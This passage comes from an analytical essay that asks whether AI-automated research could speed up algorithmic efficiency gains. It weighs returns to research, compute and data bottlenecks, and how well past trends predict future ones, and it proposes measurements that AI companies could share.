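Other figures from companies also show rapid change. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that it finds the models much more valuable than before. Research effort may therefore now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If it is, and efficiency gains haven't sped up as well, r is lower than 1.

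AI helps more with some tasks than others. Cunningham and colleagues cite tests from Anthropic and OpenAI in which models generally beat humans who had 8 to 40 hours to optimize something but often failed at complex debugging. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times faster, the whole job goes only 1.6 times as fast.

Uneven progress could produce only a temporary acceleration. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Total compute can't fall by more than half, however good that process becomes. Low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can likewise improve only twofold. An acceleration could also be limited to tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, and have much less effect on the wider economy.

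### When better algorithms have to wait for compute

The 15% threshold assumes that efficiency and training compute are interchangeable:

C = A × T,

where C is a measure of capability and T is training compute. Doubling A then doubles C at any budget. The experiments comparing LSTMs and Transformers suggest that this is wrong for the past, because the Transformer's gain grew with compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative,

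C = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 100 and A is 10, so that C is 1,000. Raising A to 100 increases C to 10,000, but raising it further does nothing until compute grows. If A is already 1,000 and T doubles to 200, C rises fourfold to 40,000. Someone who assumed C = A × T and calculated efficiency as C/T would conclude that algorithms had become twice as good, although researchers had discovered nothing new.

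In such a world, automated researchers might quickly find excellent algorithms that a developer couldn't use until it had more chips. Cunningham and colleagues say the experiments show conclusively that the simple product is wrong. That conclusion is fair for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers at the small scales tested, but the experiments don't show how strongly future methods will depend on scale. The formula with the minimum is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data.

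A milder dependence on scale could still matter a great deal. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), if algorithmic progress would have been half as fast at constant training compute, r should also be halved. That could lower r from above 1 to below 1, and Forethought considers this a very plausible obstacle to an acceleration driven by software alone.

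However, developers may have favoured large-scale methods only because their budgets were growing. If so, a long-term limit on compute could redirect research towards small training runs, a shift economists call directed technical change. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems improving themselves on fixed compute might make the same shift. The NanoGPT speedrun provides some support, but it doesn't show that similar gains would add up to a much more capable model.

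Forethought adds a reason why scale could either slow or speed up future progress. Larger budgets may give researchers access to new sets of useful methods, each of which they gradually exhaust. If so, progress slows when budgets stop growing, but past progress is also weak evidence of how many methods are available at the next scale. If an acceleration began when developers were training with 10^32 FLOP, researchers might find improvements that nobody could have noticed at 10^27.

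Larger budgets would also make such methods easier to recognise. Forethought gives the example of a world where nobody had discovered the Transformer. Even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by perhaps a factor of 100, so researchers could hardly miss it.

### Limits from experiments and training time

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and most of the rest went to experiments. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a much larger AI workforce might spend most of its time waiting for results.

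The size of this problem depends on whether experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by developers' spending on each. Suppose labour has a weight of one-third and experimental compute has the rest. If AI increases only labour, effort grows a third as fast as the AI workforce, and r must exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. But if every efficiency gain reduces the compute needed per experiment by the same factor, the number of experiments grows as fast as the workforce, and the threshold is 1 again.

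Forethought thinks experiments would need less compute. If better algorithms let a laptop train a model as good as GPT-3, any researcher could run experiments with models of that quality. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. AI researchers could design experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early, or work on prompts and software tools that need little training.

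These replies are weaker if the most valuable methods help mainly at large scale. Researchers can predict a larger model's performance from smaller models more easily when the method stays the same than when they are comparing methods whose ranking may change with scale. If they have to test each idea near the largest scale their chips allow, better algorithms don't let them run more of these tests on the same chips.

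The calculation with fixed weights may also be too optimistic, because extra labour might add almost nothing when experiments are scarce. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental compute to try to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute labour for compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive and add that nobody knows whether research needs more experimental compute as final training runs get larger.

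Training a new model also often takes months, which could delay every round of improvement. Forethought replies that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could make a run three times shorter and leave a tenfold gain for a better model. The part used to shorten training can't also improve the model, so faster rounds would each bring a smaller improvement.

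### Limits from data

If most past progress came from better data, future progress may depend on whether developers can keep improving that data. Forethought sees little problem with the quantity of data. Greater efficiency means getting the same capability from less compute and less text, and researchers can reuse data in many experiments.

Data quality is a more serious concern, because filtering text and paying experts to demonstrate their work can raise it towards the level of the best humans, but not far beyond. To go further, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any they had seen, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one. Forethought points out that reinforcement learning can already take models beyond human demonstrations, because checking a solution is often easier than finding it.

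New ideas would also come with little material for models to learn from. Current models can work with the Transformer because they were trained on a vast number of articles, discussions and programs about it. If AI systems invented a replacement, later models could train only on what AI systems had written about it. Models still need far more examples than people do to learn something new, so they might become worse at research after the switch. Developers could generate more examples or make models learn more efficiently, but both would take time and compute.

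Forethought concludes that these problems would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. If each step would have been shorter than the last, that remains true when every step takes 50% longer. In Jones's formula, this slowdown multiplies dA/dt by a constant and leaves λ and β unchanged.

This argument works if the handicap is the same at every step. If superhuman data becomes harder to produce with each improvement, β rises and r falls. The estimate of r from past progress may also be too high if it includes gains from human expertise that developers can't repeat. In Patel and Han's small models, data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain in logarithmic terms, so removing all of it would reduce an r of 1 to about a third. That is an extreme case, since AI systems could replace some of those gains. Forethought also notes that data in many areas is already near the level of top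 experts without any obvious slowdown.

### Dividing work among many AI researchers

Forethought expects that within a few years, the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. Adding so many researchers at once differs from the gradual growth behind past progress, because they may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at only 0.39 for Stockfish. With that value, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 15 times as fast.

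For a given r, a low λ makes acceleration more gradual but doesn't change whether progress accelerates. With r at 3, each doubling of efficiency takes 63% as long as the last if λ is 1 and 84% as long if λ is 0.39. Chess tests are a narrow measure of effort, so neither figure is a forecast for AI research. Forethought allows for some inefficiency of this kind. It expects the first fully automated research to have a workforce many times larger than today's, but to cut the doubling time for software only from about six months to one or two.

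METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun tests more directly how much AI agents gain from extra spending. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 in labour for each 1% reduction in training time, and their returns fell less as spending increased.

This evidence comes from one run on one task, and more capable agents may find improvements that these ones couldn't. Developers could also make each AI researcher think faster instead of running more copies, which would avoid some of the duplication. An agent that does a month's thinking in a day can build on its own results, but it still has to wait for its experiments to finish.

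## Why uncertainty about the past differs from uncertainty about the future

Economic models of research take the past rate of efficiency gains as an input, but even a precisely measured rate can be a poor guide to future gains. Linear programming, the mathematics of allocating limited resources at the lowest cost, is an example. Ho and colleagues describe a study in which successive versions of one linear programming program became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, equivalent to a halving time of 8.4 months for language models. At that pace, the software would have become another 100 million times faster over the next 19 years. A later study compared programs from around 2001 with programs from 2020 and credited better algorithms with a 9-fold speedup, or 12% a year.

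The two studies compared different programs. In the later period, the biggest advance was solving problems that could not be solved before, which a speedup doesn't measure. Still, researchers in 1995 could not have foreseen the slower pace by timing the old programs more carefully.

### Sorting the disagreements

Disagreements about language models have several causes, and more data would resolve only some of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several published yearly rates of efficiency improvement. Two of them, 3.5 and 10, cover everything that makes a model more efficient to develop, including post-training. Both estimate the same quantity, so at least one is wrong, and over three years they compound to gains of 43-fold and 1,000-fold. The paper also lists rates of 1.5 for small training runs and 2.5 for the largest ones, based on Gundlach and colleagues (whose latest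 totals imply slightly lower rates). These two could both be exactly right, because they apply to training runs of different sizes.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in a past estimate | One fit allows halving times from 4.5 to 14.3 months | More records |
| Bias in a past estimate | Developers with better methods may choose different budgets | Experiments that assign compute or methods at random |
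| Missing facts about past models | Most companies don't disclose training compute | Disclosure |
| Choice of quantity | Small or large runs, pre-training or everything | An agreed definition |
| Behaviour of known methods at larger scale | Whether a gain grows with compute | Larger experiments |
| Methods nobody has discovered | A successor to the Transformer | Mostly time |

An agreed definition would have to settle awkward cases, such as whether to count the gains from longer passages. Newer models can read much more text at once than older ones, and a model predicts the next word better when it can see more of the preceding text. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that longer passages may have lowered loss each year by 10–60% as much as algorithmic progress did. An analyst who regards handling long texts as an algorithmic achievement would include that gain, while one who wants to test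 every model under identical conditions would remove it. Neither would be mistaken, and no experiment could settle the disagreement.

How known methods behave at larger scale is partly a question about the past and partly about the future. Researchers can test it now, but the answer matters most for predicting what happens when budgets grow faster or slower than before.

### One past record, two projections

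Suppose everyone agrees that the compute needed to match an old reference method has halved exactly every eight months. Suppose too that training budgets have grown by a factor of 4.1 every year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. At least two explanations fit this record.

One is that researchers keep finding improvements that help equally at every scale. Efficiency then grows 2.83-fold a year whatever happens to budgets, and three more years bring a gain of

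2^(36/8) ≈ 23.

The other is that nobody is finding anything new. Developers keep training the same scale-dependent method with larger budgets, and its gain over the old reference rises with compute to the power s. Budgets that grow 4.1-fold a year produce a gain of 2.83-fold a year if

s = ln 2.83 / ln 4.1 ≈ 0.74.

The two explanations imply the same curve for the past but different curves for the future. In the table, every quantity starts at 1 today, and effective compute is measured relative to today's methods.

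| Explanation | Budgets over three years | Gain over the old reference | Gain over today's methods | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New improvements | Constant | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| New improvements | Grow 4.1-fold a year | 23 | 23 | 1,560 |
| Existing method, larger budgets | Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Existing method, larger budgets | Grow 4.1-fold a year | 23 | 1 | 69 |

In the last row, the training method never changes, so the gain over today's methods is 1 whether or not budgets grow. Models still improve because developers train them with 69 times as much compute. A forecaster who multiplied that 69 by the measured gain of 23 would overestimate effective compute 23-fold.

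A more precise estimate of the past rate wouldn't help us choose between the explanations. If new data showed that the halving time was between 7.5 and 8.5 months, the first projection would narrow to between 19-fold and 28-fold, and the second would still be 1.

Gundlach and colleagues distinguish this problem from the warning that a trend may end. They write that even if efficiency is certain to keep growing relative to a fixed algorithm, this "offers no guarantee of any progress at all relative to current models".

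On the fitted curves, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM rises with compute to the power of 0.39, not 0.74 as in this example. Budget growth of 4.1-fold a year would therefore multiply the gain by only about 1.7 a year, or 5 over three years. Past progress may also have come partly from new ideas and partly from larger budgets. If new ideas produced half of the doublings in the eight-month trend, as in Forethought's split of progress since 2017, the gain over today's methods would be 4.8-fold after three years.

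The gain is unlikely to fall much below 1, because developers can usually keep using the methods they have, but it could exceed 23 if research speeds up.

### What past gains can reveal about future ones

The best way to choose between these projections is to find out where past gains came from. The pure version of the second explanation doesn't fit two findings: the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score has fallen steeply since 2023, and newer recipes and datasets have brought savings to small models.

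Knowing that a past efficiency gain came from better data doesn't establish how long such gains will continue. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that better filtering of pre-training text may be a one-time boost, but they think developers may be able to keep expanding the supply of post-training data, partly because AI systems could help design new practice tasks. The same past gain could therefore support a pessimistic or an optimistic projection, depending on which kind of data produced it.

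Past rates also enter forecasts through r, the returns to research. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimate it for OpenAI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, an article for Epoch AI. They use growth rates in natural logarithms from late 2022 onwards: about 1.3 a year for spending on compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for training efficiency, which is a threefold yearly gain. They give compute a weight of about 0.67 in producing research. If labour has the remaining weight, their figures imply

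r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

If efficiency had actually grown tenfold a year, r would be 2.0, well above the threshold of 1.

However, if AI systems added only labour and experimental compute stayed fixed, Ho and Whitfill would cut r to a third of its value, assuming that labour can partly replace compute. The two values would fall to about 0.3 and 0.7, so whether compute stays fixed matters more than whether the past rate was 3 or 10. Ho and Whitfill conclude that if extra labour can't replace missing experiments at all, no value of r would produce an acceleration.

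### How published assessments treat the difference

The perplexity study by Ho and colleagues describes a past trend and lists "Limited insight about future progress" among its limitations. Progress could slow if researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, or speed up as interest and investment grow, but the study mostly leaves these possibilities aside. Its 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months covers uncertainty about the past rate under one formula. Extending that interval over three years would give a gain of 6-fold to 256-fold, which excludes the possibility of no gain over today's methods.

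The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment for policymakers published in February 2026, uses the same range for past and future efficiency gains. The body of its chapter on capabilities by 2030 cites a 2024 study for the finding that algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. In the chapter's summary, training methods "are also projected" to become two to six times more efficient each year. The chapter gives no separate reason for this projection, and the unchanged range includes no extra uncertainty about whether the past rate will continue.

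The chapter does acknowledge that uncertainty in words. It says "experts disagree about how sustainable this growth is", especially after 2030, and links the disagreement to limited energy and high-quality data. It also describes four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, and a range of possible outcomes from a plateau to rapid acceleration. A reader who takes only the factor of 2 to 6 from the summary would miss this.

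The chapter also treats compute and algorithms as separate sources of progress. It suggests that if companies cut their investment, capability gains "would depend more heavily on algorithmic progress". That follows if efficiency improves regardless of compute. But if past efficiency gains came from applying existing methods with larger budgets, lower investment would slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth.

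The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on judgement to forecast acceleration. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Unlike an interval around a historical rate, these probabilities are directly about the future.

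*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, separates estimates of past efficiency gains from a conditional projection. It cites earlier studies that put the gains at 3 to 60 times a year. It then argues that "if algorithmic progress continues unabated", limits on computing power will eventually stop working, for example if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

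The range of 3 to 60 combines central estimates from different methods, so it is not a confidence interval. A thousandfold reduction in compute would take more than six years at the lower rate and less than two at the higher one. Both durations assume that the rate will last, with no probability attached to that assumption.

Forecasters have to replace that condition with an assumption. Gundlach and colleagues cite *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, as an example of forecasts that assume smooth exponential gains in training efficiency at any level of compute. If that description is right, such forecasts adopt the first projection and give no weight to the second.

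Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. All three central estimates were above 1, and the 90% intervals were wide. Even these intervals leave out uncertainty about the model itself, because they assume that Jones's formula is right and that efficiency grew at a constant rate.

Ho and Whitfill doubt both assumptions. Jones wrote his formula for economies where researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an AI workforce might grow by orders of magnitude. The formula also puts no limit on how fast a large enough workforce could make progress, although researchers must wait for experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill's intervals therefore cover some uncertainty about past inputs and results, but not the possibility that the formula would fail in the situation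 they want to forecast. They discuss that possibility in a separate section and don't try to quantify it.

### Matching evidence to the uncertainty

Larger versions of the experiments that compared LSTMs with Transformers would show how known methods behave at scale. The existing runs used about 10^17 FLOP or less. According to the fitted curves, a Transformer should need about 14 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^17 FLOP, and roughly 90 times less to match one trained with 10^20. If the gain stopped growing at 10^17 FLOP, it would still be about 14 times at 10^20. A modest experiment could distinguish a 14-fold gain from a 90-fold one.

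A training run of 10^20 FLOP would take about three days on one H100 chip at 40% of its maximum speed. An LSTM would probably take longer, and a fair comparison would require many runs to find good settings. Even so, the experiment would cost little compared with training a leading model. The results would help divide past gains between new ideas and larger budgets, but they could not show whether researchers will find another method with a steeper slope.

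Ho and Whitfill argue that theory and statistics have already revealed much of what can be learned from the existing data, and that experiments would now be more useful. They propose studying how much progress comes from training data. If most of it does, they might consider a software-driven acceleration less likely. Patel and Han have since tested the contribution of training data in a retraining experiment on small models.

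They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. This would test whether a shortage of compute holds back research, which is hard to tell from records of past models because well-funded laboratories also differ in their staff and methods. However, the researchers with small budgets would still know about ideas that others had discovered with large ones. A short experiment might also miss the effects of a lasting shortage.

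Another proposal is to test whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers could make progress with little compute. A convincing test at the largest scale would need as much compute as training a leading model, so few organisations could run it. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the debate, partly because researchers might still interpret the results with a flawed model. They mention a less expensive option, which is to check whether past improvements came mainly from the laboratories with the most compute or from the same few researchers.

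A reader of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that these experiments were feasible and preferred to study what prevents AI systems from doing real research tasks, such as their need for large amounts of data and their difficulty in learning continually. That would help to predict when AI could replace researchers, but it wouldn't show how quickly efficiency would improve afterwards, which Ho and Whitfill's experiments are meant to address.

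AI companies already have some of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that companies could make and, in many cases, share publicly:

| What companies could provide | What it would help to determine |
|---|---|
| Training compute since 2024, including post-training | The past rate of efficiency gains |
| Efficiency gains at several levels of compute | How far past gains depended on larger budgets |
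| Research spending on staff, experiments and AI use, over several years | Growth in research effort, and therefore r |
| Results from teams with randomly assigned labour and compute | Whether extra researchers can make up for scarce compute |
| Randomised trials of how better models affect researchers' productivity | How strongly AI progress speeds up research |
| Results of autonomous AI systems on real training problems | How much research AI can do without people |

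The first item would mainly improve estimates of the past, while the experiments with teams would be more useful for predicting what happens if AI labour becomes abundant. Information on AI use within research is especially scarce. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend running models for their own research, although this spending is probably growing quickly.

Total research spending would be easier to report, but it is hard to convert into effort because wages and the price of computation change at different rates. Suppose spending triples in a year while the average price of its inputs falls by 20%. Effort then grows 3.75-fold. If efficiency also tripled, r would be 0.83, whereas it would be 1 if prices had stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish a price index suited to AI research along with their spending.

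They acknowledge that randomly assigning staff and compute to teams would be expensive. Companies could use AI agents in place of human researchers, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers' answers would be useful for small changes in a laboratory's resources, but much less reliable for a thousandfold increase in its workforce, which no manager has seen.

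No company can report the value of methods that nobody has discovered. But a company could begin to tell which of the two projections is more accurate by saving its current training recipe and dataset, then comparing them a year later with its newest ones at the same compute budget. An efficiency gain by a factor of about 2.8 would match the first projection, and a factor near 1 would match the second. One year's result could be unusual, so the company would need to repeat the comparison, preferably at more than one budget.
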